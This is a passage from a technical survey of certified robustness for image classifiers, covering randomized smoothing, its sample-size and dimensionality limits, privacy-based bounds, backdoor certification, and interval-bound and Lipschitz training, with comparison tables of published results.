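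The proof also assumes real numbers, but computers round. When software adds noise to a pixel, the last digits of the result can depend on the original pixel value. A base classifier could use those digits to distinguish the original image from the attacked one, even though true Gaussian noise would hide the difference. Ordinary networks are unlikely to do this, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any base classifier, and with rounded noise it does not. One remedy is to restrict images and noise to a fixed grid of values and derive the bound from the exact probabilities on that grid.

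### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, a finite sample can't prove that p_A is 1. With n unanimous votes and 99.9% confidence, the best lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/n). This caps the certified radius, however robust the classifier is.

| Samples, all with the same label | Lower limit on p_A | Largest provable radius | At σ = 0.254 |
|---|---|---|---|
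| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.97 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 takes 100 times as much computation and raises the largest provable radius by about 55%. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 samples. A radius of 5σ requires about 24 million, which would take more than seven hours per ImageNet picture at the speed Cohen's team reported.

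The cap matters most for images on which the vote is nearly unanimous. If the top class gets only 90% of the votes, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the radius much less, from about 0.28 to 0.32.

More noise raises the cap, since it is proportional to σ, but it also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' network with σ = 0.50 classified 57% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0. At radius 2.0 its certified accuracy was zero, because 100,000 samples can't prove a radius above 1.91 at that noise level. The network with σ = 1.00 classified only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly but still certified 19% at radius 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. (A summary table in the paper credits the 19% to σ = 0.50, which the cap rules out.)

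### How privacy theory returned

Cohen's proof does not use privacy, but Lyu and colleagues recovered the exact bound from f-differential privacy in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*. Instead of a single pair of ε and δ, this form of privacy uses a trade-off function f. For an observer guessing which of two inputs produced an output, f gives the lowest possible rate of one kind of mistake for each rate a of the other. A computation whose error rates never fall below this curve is f-differentially private. For Gaussian noise and two images at distance r, the curve is

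f(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r/σ).

Setting a = 1 − p_A gives the Neyman–Pearson limit on how far the top class can fall.

A privacy profile gives the same information by listing the smallest valid δ for every ε. In the example at radius 0.1, ε = 0.427 goes with δ = 0.034. The combined score of the classes other than the top one starts at 0.10 and can rise to at most e^0.427 × 0.10 + 0.034 = 0.187. The top class therefore keeps at least 0.813, exactly the Neyman–Pearson value. The basic privacy inequality is thus strong enough to give the Neyman–Pearson bound, provided that ε can be chosen separately for each class and radius.

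The return to privacy is useful because privacy guarantees can be combined. Suppose a classifier takes two measurements of an image and adds independent Gaussian noise at level 0.5 to each. Together, they reveal as much as one measurement with noise at level 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, so the exact bound applies with that σ. This holds even if the noisy result of the first measurement determines what the second one computes, as long as the sensitivity stays the same. A classifier can therefore use earlier results to choose later measurements and still have a certificate for the whole process.

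*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends this to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test image. The defence randomises both training and prediction. Trade-off functions describe such combinations exactly in theory, but the paper points out that they are hard to compute when the steps use different kinds of randomness. It therefore combines privacy profiles numerically. If δ(ε) is the combined profile, the prediction is safe when

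max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest possible probability of the top class after the attack, and the second is one minus the highest possible probability of the runner-up. With a single step of Gaussian noise, the condition reduces to Cohen's radius. The paper applies the condition to MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that add Gaussian noise at prediction time. For the training step, the paper uses either DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on an update and adds noise, or an ensemble whose members learn from separate parts of the data.

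*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* addresses the same difficulty by bounding the divergences for each step. When a defence trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to them, the number of possible subsets makes the density ratio in the Neyman–Pearson argument impractical to compute. The Rényi divergence gave a weaker bound than Neyman–Pearson for one step of Gaussian noise, but it is useful again here because the divergences of independent steps can be added together.

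### Why the base classifier must tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier recognises noisy images reliably. An ordinary network trained only on clean images doesn't, because its training images were nothing like the noisy ones. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise at level 0.25 typically moves it by an l2 distance of 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97.

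Cohen's team therefore trained the base classifier on noisy pictures, as Lecuyer's team had done for PixelDP. Using the same noise level for training and certification worked best, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. Li and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and noisy versions of a picture.

With training noise of 0.25, the ImageNet classifier reached 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. PixelDP's network with a design radius of 0.1 had used almost the same noise, 0.254, and was 68% accurate on unaltered pictures, but its proof could not certify even a radius of 0.145. The networks were not identical, but their similar accuracies suggest that most of the gain in radius came from the better proof.

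Randomized smoothing also did better than convex relaxation on CIFAR-10 against attacks measured in the l2 norm. Cohen and colleagues compared it with an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method. When both methods used the same small network, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed this to the convex method's training, which can restrict a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero. With a 110-layer network, which was too large for the convex method, smoothing did better at every radius. However, each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, whereas the convex certificates are deterministic.

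### Training on harder examples

Random noise rarely produces the examples on which the smoothed classifier is closest to failing. In 2019 Salman and colleagues searched for them with an attack on the smoothed classifier and trained the base classifier on the results. This is the adversarial training Mądry's team used, except that the attack targets the smoothed prediction. The certificate stays the same, because the theorem does not depend on how the base classifier was trained.

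Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, compare this method with others on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 43% to 63% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 40% at radius 1.0. MACER, which trains the classifier to maximise the certified radius directly, reached 59% and 38% at those radii. These gains required no change to the proof, so weak base classifiers caused much of what had looked like a limit of smoothing.

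### Removing the noise before classification

Training a large classifier again for every noise level takes a lot of computation. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed an alternative called denoised smoothing, in which a separate network, the denoiser, removes the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the picture. The theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier as one base classifier, so the certificate remains valid even if the denoiser makes mistakes. PixelDP's auto-encoder had served a similar purpose. On CIFAR-10, the early denoisers gave certified accuracy of 41% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 1.0, slightly lower than ordinary noise training.

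Carlini and colleagues (2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it gradually. They are trained to predict the noise in pictures at many noise levels, so a certifier can use one that somebody else has trained. The software finds the stage of that process that corresponds to noise level σ, rescales the noisy picture to match, and subtracts the predicted noise in a single step. Generating a picture normally takes many steps, but using many steps here would be slower and let errors build up.

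The cleaned picture still differs from the original by

σ × (actual noise − predicted noise).

Hedayatnia and colleagues call the resulting mismatch covariate shift, meaning that the classifier receives pictures unlike those it learned from. They found that the distance between original and cleaned CIFAR-10 pictures grew with the noise level. Carlini's team had reduced the problem by training the classifier further on pictures that had been randomly noised and then cleaned. Hedayatnia's team instead trained on pictures whose noise had been adjusted, usually with a single gradient step, to make them harder to classify after cleaning.

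The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at fixed l2 radii.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ready-made classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, trained further on cleaned pictures | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, trained further on the hardest noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

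The lower three rows come from a comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues. They appear to have rerun Carlini's method with a classifier they chose themselves, so the rows for that method may not match the figures Carlini's team published.

Part of the rise from 49% to 74% comes from better models rather than better methods. The lower rows use a classifier with 87 million parameters and a diffusion model with 552 million. Their accuracy on unaltered pictures is also higher, at 73% to 79% for the networks used at radius 0.5, compared with 67% for ResNet-50. Benefiting from better models is still an advantage of smoothing over convex relaxation. Smoothing's certificate does not depend on the network's internal structure, so any progress in recognising noisy pictures improves it.

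The CIFAR-10 results are a better test of the training methods, because Hedayatnia and colleagues kept a 110-layer network as the base classifier. Their method certified 47% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 43% for Carlini's method with further training. At radius 0.5, it certified 62.8%, slightly below the 63.4% that adversarial training had reached in 2019.

The ImageNet comparison also used only 100 pictures, so the one-point difference between the last two rows at radius 2.0 is a single picture. The figures for radius 3.0 may be too low, because Hedayatnia's team used 10,000 samples per picture instead of Cohen's 100,000. At σ = 1.00, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows at most 3 votes for other classes in 10,000 samples but about 100 in 100,000, so some pictures that failed might have passed with more samples.

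## Why does noise calibration get harder in high dimensions?

In the last ImageNet comparison, the best method certified 29% of pictures at an l2 radius of 3.0. If an attacker spreads a change of that length evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, each value moves by only about two steps out of 255. Certifying with noise against attackers who may change every pixel is therefore much harder than the l2 figures suggest. Some of this difficulty comes from geometry, some from how hard it is to compute how strongly a layer reacts to an attack, and some is unavoidable for any proof that uses only the vote shares.

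### Long noise, short certificates

Gaussian noise at level σ, added to d pixel values, has a typical length of σ√d, but the radius it certifies does not grow with d and is at most 3.81σ with 100,000 samples. This is because only the component of the noise along the direction of the attack can mask the attack, and that component has a standard deviation of σ in any number of dimensions. The other d − 1 components degrade the image without increasing the certified radius.

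An l-infinity attacker who changes every pixel by r produces a perturbation of l2 length r√d, so an l2 certificate needs a radius of at least r√d to cover this attacker.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Typical noise length at σ = 0.25 | 13.9 | 97 |
| Largest provable l2 radius at σ = 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| l2 radius needed for r = 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
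| Smallest σ that could prove it | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| l2 radius needed for r = 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Smallest σ that could prove it | 0.46 | 3.2 |

The provable radii in the table assume 100,000 samples that all receive the same label. Even then, certifying an ImageNet classifier against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel would take noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full range from black to white.

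For Gaussian noise, the conversion loses nothing if the proof uses only the vote shares, even though an l2 ball of radius 3.04 also contains changes that the l-infinity attacker cannot make, such as altering one pixel by 3. The attacker can move every pixel by r, and if the base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that change, the label would switch just beyond the certified l2 radius R. The exact l-infinity radius is therefore R/√d. PixelDP's l2 radius of 0.1 on ImageNet becomes an l-infinity radius of about 0.00019, or a twentieth of one grey level.

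On small images, the conversion still gives useful certificates. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.12 and divided its l2 radii by √3,072. It certified 62.6% of test images at an l∞ radius of 2/255, while the best non-smoothing method in their comparison certified 54.0%. But 2/255 was close to the network's limit, since with 100,000 samples it could not certify any image beyond 2.1/255. The l2 radius required for 2/255 is 0.43, or 3.6σ, so an image passes only if at most about three of those samples are assigned to other classes.

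### Larger pictures also tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues pointed out that a picture with more pixels stays recognisable under stronger noise, which is a reason to be less pessimistic. Copying each pixel of a 32 × 32 picture into a 7 × 7 block enlarges the picture to 224 × 224. A classifier can average each block, which divides the noise by 7, so noise at level 1.75 on the large picture is no worse than noise at level 0.25 on the small one. The l2 radius and √d both rise by a factor of 7, so the certified l-infinity radius stays the same.

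Blum and colleagues resized CIFAR-10 images to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against l-infinity radius were similar for all three sizes. Blum and colleagues present this as support for their theorem that the noise must grow with √d. The result supports Cohen's point equally well, because doubling the noise did little harm when the extra pixels carried no new information.

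High dimension therefore hurts only to the extent that the task depends on fine detail that averaging would destroy. A real photograph lies between the two extremes. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so some averaging is harmless, but a 224 × 224 photograph also contains detail that a 32 × 32 version lacks.

The same argument shows why a fixed l2 radius means less on a larger image. Enlarging two images by a factor of 7 in each direction also multiplies the l2 distance between them by 7. A radius of 0.5 that covers a noticeable part of the distance between two CIFAR-10 images therefore covers much less of the distance between two ImageNet images.

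### Sensitivity to l-infinity attacks

When a defence adds noise after a layer instead of to the image, l-infinity attacks make the layer's sensitivity hard to compute. For a layer with weight matrix W, the sensitivity is the largest l1 norm (for Laplace noise) or l2 norm (for Gaussian noise) of Wx over all x with entries between −1 and 1. The maximum occurs at a corner of the box formed by these x, which has 2^n corners in n dimensions.

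The l1 version is the same kind of quadratic problem that the gradient SDP relaxes, so a similar SDP would overestimate the sensitivity by a factor of less than 1.783. But its matrix would be far too large for ImageNet images.

Lecuyer and colleagues used two quick bounds instead. One multiplies the largest singular value of W by √n, where n is the number of inputs. The other multiplies the largest l1 norm of any row by √m, where m is the number of outputs. For noise added directly to the pixels, the factor √n is exact because it is the same geometric conversion as before. For other layers, the whole factor can be unnecessary. Take a layer with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 units, in which one unit copies its pixel and the rest output zero. Its true sensitivity is 1, but both bounds give 55, so the noise would be 55 times stronger than needed for the proof.

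If the noise comes after several layers, their bounds are multiplied together, and so is this looseness.

PixelDP's l-infinity results were correspondingly weak. Its MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 65% at an l2 radius of 0.39, which gives an l-infinity radius of 0.014 when divided by √784. The gradient SDP reached 65% at an l-infinity radius of 0.1. On SVHN, Wong and Kolter's method certified 59% of images at an l-infinity radius of 0.01, which corresponds to an l2 radius of about 0.56. PixelDP certified a similar share at an l2 radius of only 0.1.

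Accuracy under actual attacks was less one-sided. Against l-infinity attacks of size 0.01 on CIFAR-10, PixelDP kept 69% accuracy, 8 percentage points below the network Mądry's team trained against such attacks. At size 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy was zero and that of Mądry's network was 22%. On SVHN, PixelDP was slightly more accurate than Wong and Kolter's network for attacks up to 0.015 but less accurate for larger ones, with 23% against 33% at 0.03. Lecuyer and colleagues concluded that a practical l-infinity defence would need tighter bounds.

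### Can another kind of noise do better?

Several papers in 2020 showed that other noise distributions mostly fail to give equally natural guarantees against l-infinity attacks. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that such distributions would work for other norms.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the simplest proof in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that every pixel gets independent noise from the same continuous distribution, which is symmetric about zero and has standard deviation σ. Their base classifier adds up all d pixels and outputs the top class if the sum is below one threshold and the rival class if it is above another. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who adds r to every pixel shifts the sum by rd, with no cancellation. A shift of r ≈ σ/√d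 per pixel therefore moves the sum by about one standard deviation of its noise.

To make this exact, Kumar and colleagues limit how far out the thresholds can be, using Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the tails of any distribution with a known variance. If the top class has probability p_A ≥ ½ and the runner-up p_B, the l-infinity radius that holds for every base classifier is at most

σ/(2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

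With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the general bound is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d, so no other permitted noise can certify a radius more than about three times as large at the same σ. At p_A = 0.999, the general bound allows a factor of seven, but a sharper bound for a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise allows only 3.4.

Some noise distributions give far smaller certified radii than Gaussian noise. Uniform noise between −b and b in each pixel fills a box, and shifting the box by r along every axis leaves a fraction (1 − r/(2b))^d of it overlapping the original. When d is large, even a small shift removes most of the overlap, so the certified l-infinity radius is below 2b/d however confident the classifier is. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, that is less than a tenth of a grey level, compared with 2.7 grey levels for Gaussian noise when p_A is 0.99.

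Uniform noise works very well against l1 attacks. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived the best shape of noise for each norm, and for l1 attacks they replaced Laplace noise with uniform noise. On ImageNet this raised certified accuracy from 48% to 55% at an l1 radius of 0.5, and from 14% to 25% at 4.0. The l1 norm adds up the changes to every pixel, so an attacker gains no advantage by spreading the attack over the whole picture. Choosing the right noise distribution can help a great deal against some attackers, but not against the l-infinity attacker.

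### Noise of any distribution

Kumar's argument relies on independent noise. Blum and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked how much noise any distribution must contain. They require that, for every base classifier, the smoothed prediction is stable at radius r wherever the top class leads by more than a gap γ in probability. They prove that for l-infinity attacks the average variance per pixel must then be at least

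r²d(1 − γ)/(800γ²).

The proof starts by showing that shifting the noise distribution by any allowed attack changes the probability of any event by at most γ. Otherwise, one could build a base classifier that detects the shift, and the smoothed prediction would change. In one dimension, no interval of length r can therefore contain more than a fraction γ of the noise, so the noise must spread over a distance of at least about r/γ.

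The step to many dimensions uses attacks that change every pixel by either r or −r, so each attack has length r√d. At least d/2 of these attacks can be chosen to be perpendicular to one another (after setting some pixels to zero if d is not a power of two). The noise's spread along each of these directions must be proportional to the attack's length, and the squared spreads add up by Pythagoras's theorem. To show that the noise can't be concentrated in a few pixels, Blum's team removes the noisiest pixel, applies the bound to the rest, and repeats. This shows that the noise must have a variance of order r²d in at least 99% of the pixels.

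The theorem establishes the growth rate, but its constant is weak. For r = 2/255 on ImageNet and a gap of 0.5, the formula requires noise of at least 0.15 per pixel, while Gaussian noise needs 4.5. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, so their theorem leaves room for a distribution that needs up to 30 times less noise than the Gaussian. They also say that independent noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are fairly common. However, their tail inequality has to hold only at one point, and they show that a wide enough Gaussian gives the required stability.

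For l2 attacks, the corresponding theorem gives a variance per pixel that doesn't depend on d, so none of these results reduces the l2 radius at a fixed noise level. But they confirm that the total length of the noise has to grow as √d, even for l2. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Completing the Picture* that smoothing suffers from the curse of dimensionality for a large family of distributions.

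Yang and colleagues object that a minimum noise level is only indirect evidence, since it doesn't prove that classification fails at that level. They instead prove a limit on the certified radius directly. When the input dimension d is large, a certificate that uses only the label probabilities under random noise can't achieve nontrivial accuracy beyond an l-infinity radius of order 1/√d. This holds for every noise distribution, even one that changes arbitrarily from input to input.

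Their proof uses cotype, a property of a space that limits how short a sum of vectors with random signs can be. Under the l-infinity norm, adding up changes of size r in d different pixels gives a change of size r, whatever the signs. But a sum of d equally large differences between probability distributions, with random signs, is on average about √d times as large as one of them. Roughly, a smoothed classifier that responds to changes in single pixels must therefore respond about √d times as strongly to a change in all of them.

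### What the theorems leave open

These limits can't apply to every task. A classifier that only separates bright pictures from dark ones can average all d pixels, so noise at level σ = 0.1√d leaves an error of only 0.1 in the average. A picture whose average brightness is 0.2 above the threshold gets an l2 radius of 0.2√d and an l-infinity radius of 0.2 for any d. The noise grows with √d, as Blum's theorem requires, but the classifier still works. Yang's limit must therefore concern classifiers that need finer distinctions.

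Blum and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the dimension before adding noise, for example with an auto-encoder, though they did not test it. A simpler method is to average blocks of 49 pixels, which shrinks an ImageNet picture to 32 × 32. Averaging can't increase the largest change to any pixel, so a certificate for the small picture also holds for the original. For r = 2/255, the l2 radius the certificate needs drops from 3.04 to 0.43, but the classifier loses the fine detail. A learned encoder could keep more of the useful information, but it might also amplify an attack, so the proof would need a bound on the encoder's l-infinity sensitivity.

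Correlated noise does not solve the problem by itself. Adding the same random amount to every pixel would hide an attack that brightens the whole picture, but not one that brightens half the pixels and darkens the rest. Hiding attacks with all the sign patterns in Blum's proof takes as much total noise as before, up to a constant factor.

Using more information about the base classifier may be a better approach. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues that the limits come from the certificates, which use too little information about the classifier and miss the curvature of its decision boundary. It proposes probing the classifier with several noise distributions.

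A certified radius can be much smaller than the distance at which the smoothed prediction actually changes. Suppose the base classifier outputs the top class inside a ball around the image and a rival class outside it, and 90% of noisy copies fall inside. The Gaussian formula gives a radius of 1.28σ, as it would for a flat boundary. But in high dimensions almost all the noise is nearly perpendicular to any given attack, so moving the image barely changes how far the noisy copies are from the centre of the ball. The smoothed prediction changes only when the image has moved about 10σ on CIFAR-10 or 26σ on ImageNet.

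Measuring the top class's share at a second noise level would distinguish the two cases. If the boundary is flat, raising the noise by 10% lowers the share from 90% to 88%. If it is a ball, the share drops almost to zero, because nearly every noisy copy now lands outside the ball. A certificate that uses both measurements could rule out the flat boundary. However, real decision boundaries are neither flat nor spherical, and every further measurement requires more runs of the network.

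### A different noise level for each picture

Even against l2 attacks, a single noise level is a compromise, because the best level differs from picture to picture. For example, if 99.9% of a picture's noisy copies get the right label at σ = 0.50, its certified radius is 1.55, more than any picture can achieve at σ = 0.25. A harder picture might have 99.9% of its copies labelled correctly at σ = 0.25 but only 60% at σ = 0.50, which would reduce its radius from 0.77 to 0.13.

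Trying several noise levels on each picture and keeping the one with the largest radius makes the certificate invalid. The certificate assumes that the classifier uses the same σ on the attacked picture as on the original, but the attack may change which level is selected, and the prediction can be different at the new level.

Allowing σ to change only slightly between nearby pictures doesn't solve the problem in high dimensions. The length of Gaussian noise varies little from draw to draw, by about 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet, so a base classifier could estimate σ from the distance between a noisy copy and the original image. On CIFAR-10 it would distinguish σ = 0.25 from σ = 0.275 with about one error in 10,000. It could then output a different class at each noise level, even if the attacker had hardly changed the picture.

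A worst-case proof must cover such classifiers. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) studied noise levels σ that vary with the input, and found that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma let σ vary too little for the variation to be of much use.

The alternative is to keep σ constant around each picture and let it change abruptly elsewhere. Alfarra and colleagues (2022) did this by storing regions of the input space during testing and giving each a fixed noise level. A new picture's certificate then depends on which pictures were tested before it.

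Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the stored regions by treating the choice of noise level as another classification task. One smoothed network, the variance estimator, picks σ from a short list, and a second labels the picture using that σ. If the choice of σ is certified up to radius R_σ and the label up to R_c, the combined prediction is stable up to the smaller radius.

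This flexibility is possible because σ takes only a few discrete values and the estimator has its own certificate. Sun and colleagues credit it to a proof that uses Lipschitz continuity instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the type of proof seems less important than they suggest. The noise level is constant within the certified ball, so Cohen's theorem applies there unchanged.

To train the estimator, the team measured each training picture's certified radius at every noise level on the list, using just 100 samples per level, and labelled the picture with the level that gave the largest radius. At prediction time, the two networks share the permitted failure probability. If each gets half of the usual 0.1%, the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples falls only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The estimator needs noise at least as strong as the highest listed level so that its own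 radius doesn't limit the result. It must therefore detect whether a picture is an easy one from a very noisy copy.

On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing improved certified accuracy over earlier methods with input-dependent noise by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at l2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These gains are relative, so 20% could mean a rise from 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the reported gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Prediction took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. The method makes better use of the noise, but converting an l2 radius to an l-infinity one still means dividing it by √d.

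### Discarding the worst noisy copies

Another way to reduce the damage from noise is to discard noisy copies that look implausible or on which the classifier is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual radius formula then often fails. The problem is similar to that of choosing σ for each picture, because moving the picture also changes how many copies survive.

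The theorem uses the probability that a noisy copy both survives the filter and gets a given label. Suppose a filter discards nine copies out of ten, and the classifier assigns 90% of the rest to the top class and 10% to a rival. The probabilities are then 0.09 and 0.01, and the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 0.49σ. Using the shares among the survivors, 0.9 and 0.1, would overstate the radius as 1.28σ.

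Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the larger figure is wrong. The noise level is 1, the filter keeps only values below −1 or above 1, and the label is the sign of the value. At −0.1, about 57.6% of the kept values are negative, so the substituted formula certifies a radius of 0.19. But the majority label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using the probability that a value is both kept and given each label yields a radius of exactly 0.1.

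This correction works for any fixed filter and needs no extra runs of the network, because the software already counts the copies it discards. However, it can cancel much of the benefit of filtering. The vote shares among the remaining copies aren't enough to provide a radius, because for any share below 100%, Khilji's team can construct a filter whose decision boundary is as close to the input as they like.

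The ordinary formula remains valid if the set of accepted copies is convex. A filter that accepts only pictures whose pixels all lie within fixed limits is therefore safe. A filter based on the classifier's confidence usually isn't, because it removes the region between classes and leaves separate pieces, as in the one-dimensional example.

For some non-convex filters, a bound on how widely the survivors are spread allows a larger valid radius than the general correction. The proof uses Li and colleagues' 2018 Rényi bound. In one example with two separate bands, the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.1. The general correction certifies 0.041 and a simple version of the spread-based bound certifies 0.095, while the invalid substitution gives 0.119. The Rényi bound also certified more images than the general correction from the same samples when a filter of this type was used on CIFAR-10.2,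 a newer image set modelled on CIFAR-10.

The error also occurs outside constructed examples. Khilji and colleagues found verified cases in AuditVotes, a published system that filters by confidence, where the label changed inside the radius that the vote shares after filtering had seemed to guarantee.

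## Which datasets and models can be certified today, and at what cost?

PixelDP certified ImageNet predictions against l2 attacks in 2018, and networks with deterministic certificates followed in 2023. The common criticism that certified defences work only on small datasets is therefore out of date for l2 attacks. It is fairer for l-infinity attacks, because the standard benchmarks for deterministic certificates still stop at images of 64 × 64 pixels.

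Two methods produce most of the best deterministic results. Interval-bound training, used against l-infinity attacks, produces networks on which very simple bounds work well. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tested the latest version, AD-CERT, on three datasets. Lipschitz networks, used mainly against l2 attacks, limit how far any change to the input can move the output. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Lipschitz network called LiResNet, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this type of network to two billion parameters.

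The table compares these methods with one semidefinite result and one smoothing result. It also includes SortNet, a Lipschitz network for l-infinity attacks. A dash marks a missing value.

| Norm and radius | Dataset | Method, year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training | Time per certificate | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.1 | MNIST | Activation SDP, 2018 | 95.8% | 80% | – | 25 min to 5.5 h | deterministic |
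| l-infinity, 0.1 | MNIST | AD-CERT, 2026 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 3.3 h | 0.08 s | deterministic |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | MNIST | AD-CERT, 2026 | 98.9% | 94.0% | 1.1 h | 5 s | deterministic |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 7.4 h | 26 s | deterministic |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 4.4 h | 4 s | deterministic |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | SortNet with generated data, 2024 | 54.8% | 41.8% | – | one run | deterministic |
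| l-infinity, 1/255 | TinyImageNet | AD-CERT, 2026 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 25 h | 15 s | deterministic |
| l2, 36/255 | CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt with generated data, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | – | one run | deterministic |
| l2, 36/255 | TinyImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 45.5% | 35.0% | – | one run | deterministic |
| l2, 36/255 | ImageNet | LiResNet, 2023 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 5.3 min per pass | about 1 ms | deterministic |
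| l2, 36/255 | ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 17.8 min per pass | one run | deterministic |
| l2, 1.0 | ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 17.8 min per pass | one run | deterministic |
| l2, 1.0 | ImageNet | Randomized smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% | – | 110 s | statistical |

The compute figures come from different machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The AD-CERT times were measured on part of one A100 graphics processor and averaged over 10,000 test images, including misclassified ones, which need no verification. A "pass" is one run through the ImageNet training set on a machine with eight H100 processors. The SDP range combines the original figure, from a slightly smaller network, with the time Maleki and Adibi measured in 2026.

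The ImageNet radii are small. An l2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, moves each colour value by about a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale, and a change of 1.0 moves each by two thirds of a step.

### Training with intervals

Interval bound propagation applies the interval arithmetic that the activation SDP uses to bound hidden units to every layer of the network. At the last layer, the correct class's lowest possible score minus a rival class's highest possible score is a valid lower bound on the margin. Interval-bound training uses these worst-case margins in the ordinary classification loss, roughly doubling the computation per training step.

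Interval bounds are looser than LP or SDP bounds. For the two-unit network h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (0, 0), each ReLU's input ranges from −2r to 2r, so the interval bound on h is 4r. The LP gives 3r, the SDP gives 2.41r, and the true maximum is 2r.

Networks trained with interval bounds nevertheless have better certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter relaxations. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work: tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise, and interval training shapes the network until the interval bounds are nearly exact.

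In the two-unit network, both units are active near (1, 0), and h equals 2x₁ because x₂ cancels. Interval bounds do not account for the cancellation, so they allow h to rise by 4r instead of 2r. A network that computes 2·ReLU(x₁) gives the same output there, and its interval bound is exactly 2r. Training on intervals therefore favours networks that do not depend on one layer cancelling what another has computed, which leaves them less freedom to fit the data.

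### Mixing intervals with attacks

To recover some of the lost accuracy, newer methods combine intervals with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) × (loss on a PGD-attacked image) + α × (interval loss),

where α sets the balance. SABR instead propagates a small box around an attacked image, which keeps the intervals narrower. The resulting loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss in either method. This does not weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier computes them after training.

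AD-CERT changes the first term of this sum. It starts with a "teacher", a network of the same design that has already been trained against attacks. The new network, the "student", learns to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin, but this term stops doing so once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The interval term does not involve the teacher.

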